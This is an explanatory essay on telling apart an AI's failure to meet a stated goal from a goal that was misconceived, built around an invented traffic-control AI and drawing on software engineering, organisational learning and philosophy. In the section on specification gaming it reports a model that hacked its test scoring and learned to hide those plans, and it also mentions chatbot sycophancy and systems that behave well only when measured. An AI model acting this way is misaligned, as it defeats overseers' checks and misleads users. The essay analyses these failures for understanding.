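# Verifying that an AI delivered on a goal versus discovering that the goal was wrong

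## Setting a goal for an AI and learning from what it does

A person who gives a task to an artificial intelligence (AI) system has to tell it what to achieve. The instruction can be a sentence typed into a chat window, a target figure, or a formula that programmers use to score the system during training. Suppose a baker asks for a market survey for a second shop. If the survey skips half the streets in the district, the AI did not do what she asked. But if the survey is complete and careful, and she realises while reading it that she never wanted a second shop, only fewer hours in the first one, then the mistake was in her instruction.

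Verification means checking a result against the instruction, which is taken as given, while goal discovery means learning from a result that the instruction itself was misconceived, and how. The baker could do both in a single reading of the survey.

### Principals, goals and proxies

In law and economics, a principal is the person on whose behalf someone else acts. In AI, the principal is the person or body that sets the goal and for whom the AI acts, such as a single user, a company or a government department. The principal gives the AI a stated goal, which may be expressed in words, as a metric, or as a reward function (a formula that assigns scores to outcomes, which the system is trained to score well on). Engineers would call the stated goal a "specification". *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than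 100 participants, defines a specification as a "specific definition of desired system behaviour".

The underlying aim behind the stated goal is what the principal has reason to want, whether or not they have yet put it into words or recognised it. Even a better question at the start might not have revealed it. The baker could not have told the AI that she wanted shorter days, because she did not know it until she read what a second shop would involve.

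Many aims are also hard to measure, even when everyone agrees on them. A school inspector cannot measure education directly or fully describe it, so she counts exam passes as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the aim. Anyone who picks a proxy assumes that it will still track the aim once somebody works hard to improve the score.

Outcome feedback is whatever the principal learns from the results of the AI's work. It includes the AI's own report, independent measurements, complaints from people affected by the result, and anything the principal notices while living with it.

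### An invented example: the thirty-minute commute

In a hypothetical city, the average commute is 40 minutes, and the council is tired of complaints about traffic. The council gives an AI system control over traffic signals, road signs and the bus network, and tells it to cut the average to 30 minutes.

Some months later the AI accurately reports an average of 29 minutes, but residents come to hate the result. Part of the gain came from diverting through-traffic onto residential streets that used to be quiet. The rest came from closing bus stops that few people used, which made the buses faster for the remaining riders.

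Some invented figures show how the average commute can really fall while the public gets angry. Suppose the city has 100,000 commuters. Closing the stops adds 15 minutes per trip for 2,000 of them, who now walk to a stop further off, and saves 2 minutes each for 60,000 others. The losses total 30,000 minutes and the savings 120,000, so the average across all 100,000 commuters falls by nine-tenths of a minute. By the council's measure this is progress, and the result would be the same whether the 2,000 were athletes or people with bad knees. The measure is even worse at capturing the harm to residential streets, because it covers only commuting time. A retired man who now has lorries passing his bedroom window does not commute, so he is not in the average, and neither are the noise, the fumes and the harder crossing for his neighbour's children.

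The council is the principal, as defined above, although it acts for the residents, and much of its outcome feedback will come from them. Its stated goal is "Cut the average commute from 40 minutes to 30." The council used the average commute as a proxy because its underlying aim is harder to write down, something like a city where getting to work takes less out of people's lives. Quiet streets were always part of that aim, but nobody had mentioned them because the city already had them and no one had proposed taking them away.

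### One round of goal refinement

The council has set a goal and seen the result, including the angry residents, and it can still revise the goal. Repeating these three steps is called goal refinement.

The councillors began by turning a vague dissatisfaction into a target. They chose commuting time because voters complained about it and the city already had the data. Setting a target almost always leaves something out, since one short enough to give an AI won't cover everything people care about.

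The council then delegated the plan to the AI without telling it which signals to retime or which stops to close. Delegating would have gained the council little if it had made those choices itself. But this freedom also let the AI include residential streets in the plan, since the instruction did not rule them out and using them lowered the average.

The results then came in at different speeds. The council had the average within days of the last change, and could have checked it against its own road sensors. The letters took some weeks to arrive. A councillor happened to walk home along one of the newly busy streets and found it unpleasant. Other effects might take years to show, such as a corner shop losing its elderly customers after the stop outside closed.

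The council now has to revise the goal, and it has several options. It could keep the target of 30 minutes and forbid through traffic on residential streets. It could accept an average of 34 minutes and leave every bus stop where it was. It could also decide that commuting time was a poor target and ask for buses that run on schedule. The letters and the councillor's walk help a good deal in choosing between these options, but the figure of 29 minutes doesn't, because it would be the same whichever one the residents preferred.

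Whatever the council picks becomes the stated goal of the next round, which can go wrong in a new way. A ban on extra traffic in residential streets might push the cars onto the main road past the hospital. The council would then learn that it cares about ambulances getting through, and add that to the goal. People who work this way expect the goal to get less wrong each time, and they rely on what they learn from each round to correct it.

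### Longer tasks and staged releases

People discovered that their goals were wrong by seeing the results long before AI. A client might walk through a finished house and wish they had asked for a different kitchen. But an AI can now do more work between one check and the next.

Much of the work that people delegate now goes to AI agents. Song and colleagues define an agent as an AI system that can plan toward goals and carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight. The best-known measure of how long those tasks can be comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled people to do tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success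 from the human time. The agent's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures difficulty, and the agent's own working time is usually several times shorter, so a principal who delegates a day of work may have it back the same morning.

The time horizon of AI models has grown past a working day. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, could complete tasks that take a human programmer 12 hours. When METR added a newer Anthropic model to the chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), that November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue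 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that the update added tasks that take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones.

These numbers apply to a particular kind of task. METR's main suite consists of self-contained problems that a computer can score, and METR points out that most jobs are messier. Its researchers found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. Results were similar on the open-ended tasks in the November update. Newsroom America reported that models had to design new AI evaluations, and that the METR staff who scored them considered none useful. Agents struggle with such tasks partly because developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. That method works well where software can check an answer, as in coding and mathematics, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

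OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents are also finishing more of the company's own research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% in March 2026 to 35% in October, and for two-to-four-hour tasks it rose from 23% to 46%. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These rates cannot be converted into METR's horizons, because the tasks and scoring differ, but a 12-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can be relied on to do any given 12 hours of office work. Even so, OpenAI's researchers delegate heavily. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent computation a day in October, up 62% in a month.

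Agents can do a day's work or more, but the best evidence for this comes from tasks where someone decided in advance what would count as success. The person who writes such a task also writes its test, and success means only passing that test. No one has to live with the result, so no one discovers that it was the wrong thing to ask for. The commute is different, and so is a lot of ordinary work. Lee noted that in real jobs, goals may evolve along the way and people may disagree about whether someone did the job well. As agents take on longer assignments of this sort, an agent can achieve much of a wrong goal before the principal first looks at the result.

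AI developers run a version of the same cycle on their own products, which they call iterative deployment. A company releases systems in stages, watches what happens and adjusts the next stage. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, says that OpenAI, the company he heads, has long had a strategy of "deploying systems iteratively, and learning from their interactions with the world". He traces the policy to GPT-2, an early language model. OpenAI was nervous about releasing the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Altman now thinks the worry was misplaced and credits the episode with showing OpenAI the value of releasing in steps.

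OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gives the reasoning at more length. The company now expects powerful AI to arrive in a series of steps, not in the single jump it once expected. The only way to prepare for a single jump would be to practise for it and to treat today's systems with more caution than their abilities seem to call for. With a series of steps, OpenAI thinks the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. Much of what it hopes to learn concerns threats and misuse, or whether its systems behave as it meant them to. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, has a wider purpose (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the company's term for AI systems that are generally smarter than humans). The statement argues that gradual release allows people collectively to "figure out what they want while the stakes are relatively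 low". This reason for releasing in stages is goal discovery, with society at large as the principal that doesn't yet know what it wants.

OpenAI sells access to these systems and has an obvious interest in releasing them, so its statements are good evidence of its policy but weak evidence that the policy works. The company also leaves itself room to depart from the policy. In the earlier statement, OpenAI wrote that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifted. In the later one, it mentions confining a risky model to controlled settings or trusted users, or releasing only the tools and technologies that the model develops. These measures might be prudent, but they would leave fewer people outside the company with first-hand experience of the model, and so fewer who could report that it was not what they wanted.

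The council could also lose part of what it learns from its results. It would lose verification if it could no longer tell whether 29 is the true average, perhaps because the sensors feed the same AI that writes the report. It would lose goal discovery if the figure were sound but the residents' letters stopped arriving, or arrived only as a summary saying that residents are broadly content. The claim examined here is that losing goal discovery is worse for a principal who works by goal refinement, because a mistake in the goal that nobody can notice carries over into every later round. A city that cannot trust its own numbers is in real trouble, though, and many people would consider losing verification more serious.

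## Two different questions a result can answer

The 29-minute average and the residents' letters came out of the same few months of traffic control, but the council has to compare them with different things. In verification, it compares the result with the stated goal and treats any shortfall as a fault in the AI's work. In goal discovery, it compares the result with the underlying aim and uses any difference to revise the goal. If the AI did what the council told it to do and the result still disappoints, the goal was misconceived, meaning it would have disappointed the council even if the councillors had stated it well and the AI had fully achieved it. A councillor who knows only that people are unhappy doesn't yet know what the next target should be.

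Some notation makes the relation clearer. Let R be the result, G the stated goal and A the underlying aim. Then, loosely,

R − A = (R − G) + (G − A).

The left side is the distance between what the principal got and what they have reason to want. Verification measures R − G, and goal discovery attempts to estimate G − A.

Aims are rarely numbers, so nobody can really do this subtraction, but a simplified example shows why it matters that there are two terms. Suppose an average commute of 34 minutes would be best for residents, because anything lower would mean removing bus stops they would miss. The council asks for 30, and the AI only gets it down to 34. The result is four minutes above the target, and the target is four minutes below what is best for residents, so the two errors cancel. The council concludes that the AI failed, and since residents don't complain, it gets no sign that the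 target was too low. The following year, a better system reaches 30, and residents start complaining about the missing stops.

### The four combinations

An AI can deliver or fail to deliver on a goal whether or not the goal is sound. A goal is sound if achieving it would serve the underlying aim. Whether it would depends on the city as much as on the wording of the goal. In a city where every residential street is a dead end and every bus stop is busy, an AI could reach the 30-minute target only by timing the signals better and running the buses more reliably, so the target would do no harm. The same target was misconceived in the council's city because the easiest ways to save time there were to send traffic through quiet streets and cut little-used stops.

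| | The goal is sound | The goal is misconceived |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI delivered** | The average falls to 29 minutes through better signals and more reliable buses. Residents are pleased. *Repair: none. Keep the goal or move on to another.* | The average falls to 29 minutes, with lorries on residential streets and bus stops closed. *Repair: change the goal. The AI's work on it was fine.* |
| **The AI did not deliver** | The average stays at 38 minutes because the AI mistimed the signals. *Repair: fix or replace the AI and keep the goal.* | The average stays at 38 minutes, and the lorries and closures come anyway. *Repair: change the goal first, then fix the AI.* |

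A council that misreads its position in this table will fix the wrong thing. If the AI delivered on a misconceived goal but the councillors blame it for the angry letters, they will buy a better system, keep the target, and get an average of 27 minutes with still more lorries. They can just as easily make the opposite mistake. If a faulty signal controller has spoiled a sound plan, they may decide that residents never cared about commuting time and drop a target that would have served those residents well.

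In the bottom right cell, the order of repairs matters. An incompetent AI gives some protection while the goal is misconceived, so fixing the AI before the goal only brings the bad outcome sooner.

### What each of them needs

To verify the result, the council needs a criterion, a measurement and a report it can trust. To turn "the average commute" into a criterion, the council has to decide whether the average includes people who walk to work, and whether the clock starts at the front door or at the bus stop. If it starts at the bus stop, the figures leave out the 15 extra minutes that some passengers now spend walking to a stop further away. The measurement has to come from sensors or surveys that cover enough trips. Few councillors will go through the raw data themselves, so the council depends on whoever turns it into a report.

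With all of this, the council could give the job to an auditor in another country who had never seen the city and didn't care about it. She could say with confidence whether the average was 29, but she couldn't tell from the same papers whether the council should have wanted 29.

Goal discovery first requires a way to notice effects that nobody specified. A screen that displays the average commute doesn't show the noise outside a retired man's bedroom. The council could add noise to the screen, but only after someone had thought of it, and the next surprise would be something else. Goal discovery therefore has no natural end, unlike verification, because nobody can list all the effects that nobody thought of.

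Somebody also has to judge those effects by standards that go beyond the specification. The councillor who walked home along a busy street found it unpleasant, though the AI's instructions didn't count that as a fault. If the council had instead told a clerk to read the residents' letters and pass on only the ones about commuting time, the clerk would have seen every complaint about noise and thrown it away.

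Finally, the principal must be able to revise the goal. If the council had signed a five-year contract that paid a supplier for every minute cut from the average, its officials might learn within months that the target was wrong but have to keep pursuing it, so the discovery would not improve the next round.

Goal discovery also depends on verification. If the reported average of 29 minutes is false and the true average stayed at 40, the residents' bad mood is poor evidence about life with a 30-minute commute, because they haven't had one. Verification doesn't require goal discovery, since the foreign auditor can check the average without any opinion on whether it was worth cutting.

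### Building the product right and building the right product

The best-known version of this distinction comes from software engineering. In a 1984 article in *IEEE Software*, the engineer Barry Boehm described verification as "building the product right" and validation as "building the right product". A program can match every line of its specification and still be useless to the people who ordered it.

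In their textbook on software testing, Pezze and Young explain where verification and validation fall in a project. Engineers write several descriptions of a program, from a general specification down to a detailed design, and then write the code. To verify the program, they check each description against the one above it and the code against the descriptions. To validate it, they look for discrepancies between the specification and people's actual needs. NASA's software handbook similarly describes validation as a way to make sure engineers have defined the right behaviours before they build anything.

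The word "validation" is used less consistently than the slogan suggests. Boehm's article also formally defined validation as evaluating finished software for compliance with its requirements, and a later engineering standard uses much the same wording. By that definition, software that met foolish requirements would pass. Someone who hears that a system "passed validation" should find out whether anyone checked that the requirements themselves were right.

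Even in the broad sense, validation differs from goal discovery in timing. Engineers can validate a specification before any product exists, by interviewing users or showing them a prototype, whereas goal discovery starts from a result. The distinction is not sharp, since a prototype is a small result, but it matters for people like the baker, who would not have benefited from an interview beforehand.

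Aviation offers some evidence on which check fails in practice. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) draw on their long experience with safety-critical systems to describe how engineers build something like an autopilot. Engineers describe the aircraft and its surroundings, state what the system should do, look for circumstances that could lead to harm, and write safety requirements to deal with them. They then validate the requirements by checking that these remove or reduce every hazard, and revisit the earlier steps if new hazards appear. Later, they verify that the specification and the finished system satisfy the requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby say that failed verification has caused no accidents of modern aircraft, and they trace all failures of modern aircraft to the validation of requirements, sometimes along with the steps that lead up to it.

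Their main example is the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft's MCAS software could push the nose down when a sensor reported that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. The requirements did not properly address the chance that a single sensor would fail, or what would happen if it did.

Bloomfield and Rushby state this record in a few sentences without citing a list of accidents, and they presumably mean failures of the aircraft's own systems, since pilots and weather also cause crashes. The record doesn't show that verification matters less, because the lack of accidents is partly a result of aircraft makers' slow and expensive reviews and tests. It also provides little evidence about people who discover that they wanted something else. Everyone at Boeing wanted the aircraft to stay in the air, but they missed a hazard. The crashes are good evidence that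 a team can be excellent at meeting requirements and still have the wrong ones.

### The thermostat

Chris Argyris, who studied organisations at Harvard, came to the distinction through disappointing computer systems. *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems* (Argyris, 1982) defines learning as identifying and correcting errors, and compares one kind of learning to a thermostat. A thermostat set to 68 degrees Fahrenheit turns the heat on when the room is colder and off when it is warmer. Argyris calls this single-loop learning because the setting of 68 is never questioned. Double-loop learning would be like a thermostat that could also check whether 68 was the right setting.

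A thermostat does a simple kind of verification by checking whether the room temperature matches the setting. It can heat an empty house all winter without registering an error, because the only error it can detect is a difference between the two. Argyris thinks most organisational learning is of this sort. He includes organisations' information systems, their quality control and even the audits of their quality control, all of which people designed to keep work within existing policy.

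One reason is that managers can't follow everything their staff do, so they set a standard with some tolerance and step in when performance falls outside it. Argyris says this practice, management by exception, deliberately leaves gaps in what managers know. It saves a lot of time and suits verification well. But a manager who hears only about departures from the standard will hear nothing if the standard is bad and everyone meets it. Reports also become more abstract as they move up, because senior managers need figures they can compare across many places. The reports therefore leave out local details like the ones in which the council found its noisy street.

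Argyris describes a large newspaper whose top managers treated their dealings with one another as contests to win. They insisted that a clearer structure and tighter financial information would fix this. Argyris doubted it but helped them find technical advice. A year later, the managers had the financial system they had asked for, and some of the errors it was built to find had disappeared. The harder errors were hidden inside the system and had become more difficult to see. The managers who had most resisted discussing their rivalry admitted that the system had made the rivalry harder to deal with. This is one case from Argyris's own consulting work, and the outcome matched his prediction, so it shows how such things can happen but not how often.

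Double-loop learning is slightly broader than goal discovery, because Argyris uses the term for any inquiry into underlying objectives and policies, whether or not a result prompted it. He also says that errors become much harder to correct when correcting them would get a person or department into trouble. Often someone chose the goal and defended it in meetings, so this obstacle hinders goal discovery more than routine checking.

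### The shopping list

The oldest of these sources is *Intention* (1957), by the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. In section 32, she imagines a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists might end up identical. But if the shopping list says butter and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and it would be absurd for him to fix it by changing "butter" to "margarine" on the list. If the detective writes "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's record. As Michael Thompson explains in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the detective corrects a mismatch by changing his list, and the shopper by changing what is in his basket.

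In terms of verification, the shopping list is the stated goal, the basket is the result, and the detective's record is the report. A principal who never sees the basket can only compare the list with the record, and the two can match even when the basket contains margarine instead of the butter on the list.

Philosophers usually describe Anscombe's contrast as one of "direction of fit", meaning that a belief ought to fit the world, while the world ought to fit an intention. Frost (2012) argues in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises* that this idea is hopeless because the two relations are not mirror images. On Frost's reading, Anscombe is really distinguishing a mistake in judgment from a mistake in performance. That reading is more useful here, since a principal with a disappointing result needs to know what kind of mistake somebody made.

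Anscombe allows that the shopping list itself can be at fault. She writes that the mistake lies in the performance only if the mismatch "and this alone" constitutes a mistake. Some things on the list might not be for sale, and if the man could have known that, he made an error of judgment in writing it. Her example is a list for shopping in Oxford that includes tackle for catching sharks, which nobody would blame the shopper for failing to buy.

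Anscombe's faulty list includes something the shopper can't get. A misconceived goal is harder to notice because the shopper may well achieve it. Suppose the man buys everything on his list for a dinner party, including beef, and remembers as he unpacks that his guests are vegetarians. The list, the basket and the detective's record all match, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the mistake. He would need to check them against what his guests eat.

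### The terms in AI safety

AI safety researchers have adopted the engineers' terms. Song and colleagues define verification as giving justifications or guarantees that a system meets its specification, which they summarize as "did I build the system right?" They define validation as ensuring that the specification and the final system meet the needs of "the user, developer, or society". They warn that other researchers use these words differently, and they don't claim that their own definitions are better.

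Validation is harder here than it was for Boehm's programmers because of the range of people whose needs count. The company that sells the traffic system, the council that bought it and the man with lorries under his window may all need different things, and a specification that suits one of them may fail another. Song and colleagues consider such disagreement fundamentally unsolvable, though they point to voting as one widely accepted way to manage it.

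They also see a difficulty with a single user, because existing methods for aligning AI assume that a person's preferences are fixed and consistent. In fact, preferences shift, depend on context and sometimes contradict each other. They want researchers to work on remedies that include helping users "meaningfully analyse and update their preferences over time", which is close to asking for better goal discovery. Song and colleagues report that, in practice, much of the field takes alignment to mean the narrower goal of "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". A system could fully meet that definition while carrying out an intention that its user will regret.

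### One complaint, two messages

People keep losing this old and useful distinction partly because evidence on both questions, whether the AI delivered and whether the goal was right, usually arrives in the same complaint. A resident who writes that the traffic scheme is a disaster may mean that her journey still takes 40 minutes, or that it takes 29 but the noise keeps her awake. In the notation above, she feels R − A, the whole distance between the result and what she has reason to want. She has no reason to divide it into a part due to the AI and a part due to the council, and everyday English doesn't require her to, because "it didn't work" covers both.

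A thumbs-down on a chatbot's reply doesn't show whether the chatbot failed to do what the user asked or the user asked for the wrong thing. Suppose a man asks for a formal letter of application. He might press the button because the letter names the wrong employer, or because it is as formal as he asked and he sees, on reading it, that it makes him sound like a solicitor. The company receives the same signal in both cases. If it uses that signal to train the chatbot, it penalises the chatbot both times, even though the second letter followed the man's instruction.

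Approval can also mislead. Song and colleagues note that training a chatbot to say things users approve of can teach it to pander to their opinions. A user who shows such a chatbot a bad business plan may get praise and press thumbs-up. His thumbs-up is evidence that he was pleased, not that the plan was sound, and the praise has made him less likely to discover the plan's flaws.

A follow-up question can separate the messages: "Would you have been happy with the result if it had been exactly what you asked for?" If the man says yes, the fault lies in the letter, and if he says no, it lies in the request. If he doesn't know, the principal can only estimate how to divide the blame, based on how often the AI fails and how often goals of this sort turn out to be bad.

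### Alignment failures and specification gaming

This distinction is separate from the one between outer and inner alignment, though readers who know some AI safety may confuse the two. Outer alignment is the match between the objective that developers use in training and what they intend. Inner alignment is the match between that objective and what the trained system actually pursues, which may be something else that happened to score well in training. Both terms concern faults in passing an intention on to a machine, and people who use them normally assume that the intention is correct. The council could have a system with neither fault, which pursued the shorter average commute the councillors had in mind, and still receive the letters.

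Some writers extend "outer alignment" to cover what people would want after reflection, so they would also count a misconceived goal as an outer alignment failure. But inner and outer alignment classify faults by where they enter a system, whereas verification and goal discovery are things a principal does with a result. Verification might reveal an inner alignment failure as a missed target, or fail to detect it if the system behaves well whenever someone is measuring.

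Specification gaming is easier to confuse with a misconceived goal, because in both cases the system can score well and still disappoint everyone. A system games its specification when it follows the letter of its instructions but defeats their obvious purpose. Song and colleagues describe an AI system that wrote "let's hack" and exploited weaknesses in how its programming work was scored, producing solutions that passed the tests without solving the problems. When its developer trained it not to make such plans, it learned to disguise them.

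The traffic AI could do something similar by holding cars at a red light just short of the sensor that starts the clock, which would shorten recorded journeys but not real ones. Any councillor who heard of this would object immediately, without having learned anything new about what she wants for the city. The fix is a better measurement, or an AI that doesn't exploit a bad one. Song and colleagues compare such failures to the story of King Midas, but Midas is a better example of discovering that the goal was wrong. He meant it when he asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and he discovered the problem with his wish only when he tried to eat.

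One way to tell the two apart is to ask what the principal would have said if someone had described the outcome beforehand. The council would have refused the trick at the red light at once, but it might well have agreed to the outcome of a misconceived goal. The commute example involves both problems. If the AI had shown the councillors a map with lorries routed past people's bedrooms, they might have said no and added a line to the instruction. But they would probably have approved the closure of bus stops that hardly anyone used without discussion, and learned what those stops were for only after closing them.

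## What it means for a goal to be wrong

The 30-minute target could be wrong in three ways. The council might word it badly, leave out things it already cares about, or want something it should not want.

### Three faults in one target

Suppose the councillors meant the average commute of people who live in the city. They didn't specify this in their instruction, and the road sensors also count everyone who drives in from the suburbs. The AI speeds up the suburban roads and the average falls, but residents' journeys take as long as before. The councillors are right that this isn't what they meant. They need to reword the instruction, and they could have worded it correctly on the first day if anyone had asked whose commute they meant.

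In the lorry case, the wording of the target was accurate but incomplete, because it left out the councillors' concern for quiet streets. They already value quiet streets, so they will recognise the oversight and add a condition to the target. A patient interviewer might have learned this from them beforehand, but only if she had thought to ask about lorries.

Now suppose the council gets all of that right. The target covers residents only, protects quiet streets and keeps every bus stop open, and the AI delivers an average journey of 30 minutes. A year later, people are as worn out as ever. They were tired because they never knew whether the bus would take 20 minutes or 55, so they left home early every day to be safe, and they still do. The council wanted short journeys, asked for them clearly and got them, but it should have wanted predictable journeys.

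Short journeys were clearly the wrong goal, while the confusion about suburban drivers was only a problem of wording. The lorries are a borderline case, because it is unclear how much a council has to mention to state its goal well. Few people would expect a council to list everything good about its city that the AI should not destroy.

### Revealed, refined and constituted targets

In *The Boundaries of Automation*, Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026) ask whether people will still have to take part in a task once AI systems are good enough to do all of it. They argue that for some tasks people will, because nobody has settled beforehand what would count as success. They call whatever determines success at a given moment the "target", and distinguish three things that can happen to it when someone sees a result.

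A target is revealed when the person had it all along but couldn't yet express it. For example, a researcher may know what her paper contributes but find the words only after several drafts. A target is refined when it becomes more specific without changing direction, as when the researcher wants a persuasive paper and works out that this means a clear, rigorous and accessible one. A target is constituted when the standard itself forms or changes. A designer might set out to make something minimalist, look at some alternatives and decide that accessibility matters more.

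Their main example is a user who asks for a picture of a modern coffee shop. After seeing several, she realises she wants a warm, quiet neighbourhood café. The pictures she turns down may have nothing wrong with them, since they show the kind of place she asked for.

Revelation covers the cases of the suburban drivers and the lorries, since the council already had the standard that the AI lacked. Refinement need not involve a fault. A council that wants less tiring journeys, and gradually works out what that means for bus timetables, was only vague at first. Constitution comes closest to covering the goal that the council should not have held, but Fourati and colleagues call a target constituted when the standard has changed, whether or not the old one was a mistake.

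Their model keeps change and approval apart. They write G for the target and let the next target depend on the whole history H of the interaction:

G(t+1) = Φ(H(t)).

Here t counts the rounds, and Φ is whatever process turns the history into a new target. A separate variable, S, represents how the person evaluates things, including how far she endorses her current target. A target can become more definite without becoming more desirable, and a person can like a picture but reject the target it meets. We could use this notation to record that the council moved from short journeys to predictable ones, but it would not be enough to show that the move was a correction.

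Fourati and colleagues consider the objection that such targets are never really new. The designer may have cared about accessibility all along and only noticed when she saw the alternatives. They accept this objection for some revealed targets but think it weaker for refined ones, which began only as a broad direction, and for constituted ones, where they say the standard itself changes. But the objector disputes that the standard changes. They also concede that the behaviour they would look for in experiments, such as people rewriting their criteria or reversing their preferences, could have other causes.

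The closed bus stops raise the same difficulty. The councillors would have approved the closures, which suggests that they held the wrong goal. But suppose they change their minds after learning that a woman of 80 who used to ride to the market twice a week now stays at home. They would always have said that people like her mattered. Perhaps, then, their goal wasn't wrong, and they just didn't know who used the stops.

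### Hume's objection

On one old and influential view, every supposed mistake about a goal is really a mistaken belief. Hume argues in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), that reason can correct a person's beliefs but never their final goals, the things they want for their own sake.

Hume says reason has two uses, tracing relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and finding out what causes what. Arithmetic alone never moves anyone to act. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt. Knowing what causes what doesn't move people either, unless they already care about the cause or the effect. So reason alone can't start an action, and Hume concludes that it can't stop one either, since only a contrary impulse could stop an impulse.

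Hume also argues that passions, his word for desires and emotions alike, can't be false. A belief can be false because it represents the world and may represent it wrongly, but a passion doesn't represent anything. A man who is angry is simply in a certain state, as he is when he is thirsty or more than five feet tall.

Hume accepts that people may call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or when the person chooses means that won't achieve what they want. Even then, he says, the fault lies in the judgment and not in the passion. Without a false judgment, no preference is contrary to reason, even if someone were to "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". He says the same about preferring what one admits is one's own lesser good.

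On Hume's view, a council that knew exactly how a 30-minute average would affect residents, and still wanted it, would be making no mistake of reason, even if the residents loathed it. A goal would be one the council "should not have held" only if the council held it because of a false belief. Hume's followers can still speak of an underlying aim, but they have to understand it as what the principal would want if their beliefs were true.

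Hume can also explain why people change their minds. He might want some fruit because he thinks it tastes excellent, but "whenever you convince me of my mistake, my longing ceases".

### Dewey and Millgram

The philosopher John Dewey denied that people settle on their goals before they start thinking about how to reach them. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939) and other works, he called the goal that guides an action an "end-in-view", and he thought people should hold it provisionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey’s Moral Philosophy* illustrates this with a woman who is walking to a lake and comes to a deep ditch. She could cross on a log, but the log is narrow at one end, her balance is poor and there is a hungry-looking bear on the far side. Once she has worked out what reaching the lake would involve, she no longer much wants to go.

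For Dewey, to judge that something is worth having is to predict that an action will have certain consequences and that one will value them. People test the prediction by acting on it. If they dislike the consequences, they may have to revise their goal as well as their methods, just as a doctor whose treatment fails may question the diagnosis.

He has better cases against Hume than the lake. A Humean can say that the woman would still like to be at the lake but would like even more not to break her neck or meet the bear, so neither desire was corrected.

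Dewey's better example is a man buying a suit. He normally cares more about a low price and durability than about style, but he needs this suit for interviews that could lead to a much better job. He can't work out from his old priorities how much style should count now, because he formed them for other purposes. In deciding, he comes to value style more than he did. Dewey grants that at any moment people value some things without having examined them, and that they need such things to guide their choices. They may still examine them on another occasion.

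The philosopher Elijah Millgram holds that experience can give people new ends. In *Pleasure in Practical Reasoning* (1993), he describes Michelle, who looked after office plants for a living. She nursed a nearly leafless tree back to health because replacing it would have been expensive. She found the work thrilling and came to want to care for trees and, more generally, to bring living things back to health. Pat had the opposite experience. She waited tables in New York while trying to become a dancer, and kept losing jobs, each sooner than the last. She took a long time to see what was making her miserable, but on the first day of another job she quit before taking an order.

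Millgram compares what happened to them with observation. Someone who opens the refrigerator and sees milk comes to believe, without inferring it, that there is milk. He argues that pleasure is a similarly direct judgment that what one is experiencing is desirable, and displeasure a judgment that it isn't. Either can mislead, as an addict's pleasure does, but eyesight also misleads people, and they still rely on it. On this account, when the councillor disliked walking home along the busy street, her discomfort was evidence about the street as well as a harm to be counted.

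According to Buckareff's review, Millgram's *Practical Induction* (1997) gives this kind of learning its name and compares it with how people generalise about facts. For example, after enough good pints of Guinness, a drinker concludes that Guinness is worth drinking. Millgram thinks people need to reason like this because they keep encountering situations where their existing desires are no help. In an interview on the podcast Conversations with Tyler, he complained that people attend to experience when they want facts but discount it when deciding what to do, assuming that they are "supposed to know what they want already".

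### The Humean reply

A Humean can accept everything that happened to Michelle and say that only her belief about trees changed. She always wanted enjoyable work, and she learned that looking after trees is enjoyable. Buckareff supports this objection with the philosopher Gilbert Harman's rule that if ordinary reasoning about facts is enough to reach a conclusion, nobody should credit the person with a special kind of reasoning about ends.

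Millgram answers that this is wrong about what Michelle wanted. Suppose a man wants strong convictions, whether true or not. He notices that well-groomed, sincere young men with attaché cases always persuade him, so he seeks them out. Once he knows why he is listening to them, they will stop persuading him. Similarly, if a person sought out pleasures while believing that they were no evidence of what was worth doing, the pleasures would seem hollow and soon stop being pleasures. Michelle can examine her reasoning without any such effect, because it concerns the trees.

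He also argues that the Humean has to explain every discovery by a desire the person already had. Suppose someone wants a blender and decides on a food processor instead. The Humean says she really wanted some impressive kitchen appliance. Then she gives up the food processor for a set of expensive spices, and the Humean has to fall back on something like a desire for excitement in the kitchen. Each step makes the supposed desire more general, and the natural place to stop is a desire for happiness. But that desire doesn't guide anybody until they have worked out what their happiness would consist of, which is what they were trying to learn.

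Buckareff is not certain that this defeats the objection, since at least some of the conclusions Millgram has in mind look like predictions, and prediction is ordinary reasoning about facts. The Humean can reasonably say that the council always wanted residents to be less tired and falsely believed that shorter journeys would achieve this. But the council couldn't have given the AI only that general wish, because somebody had to decide what would make residents less tired, and that decision was wrong.

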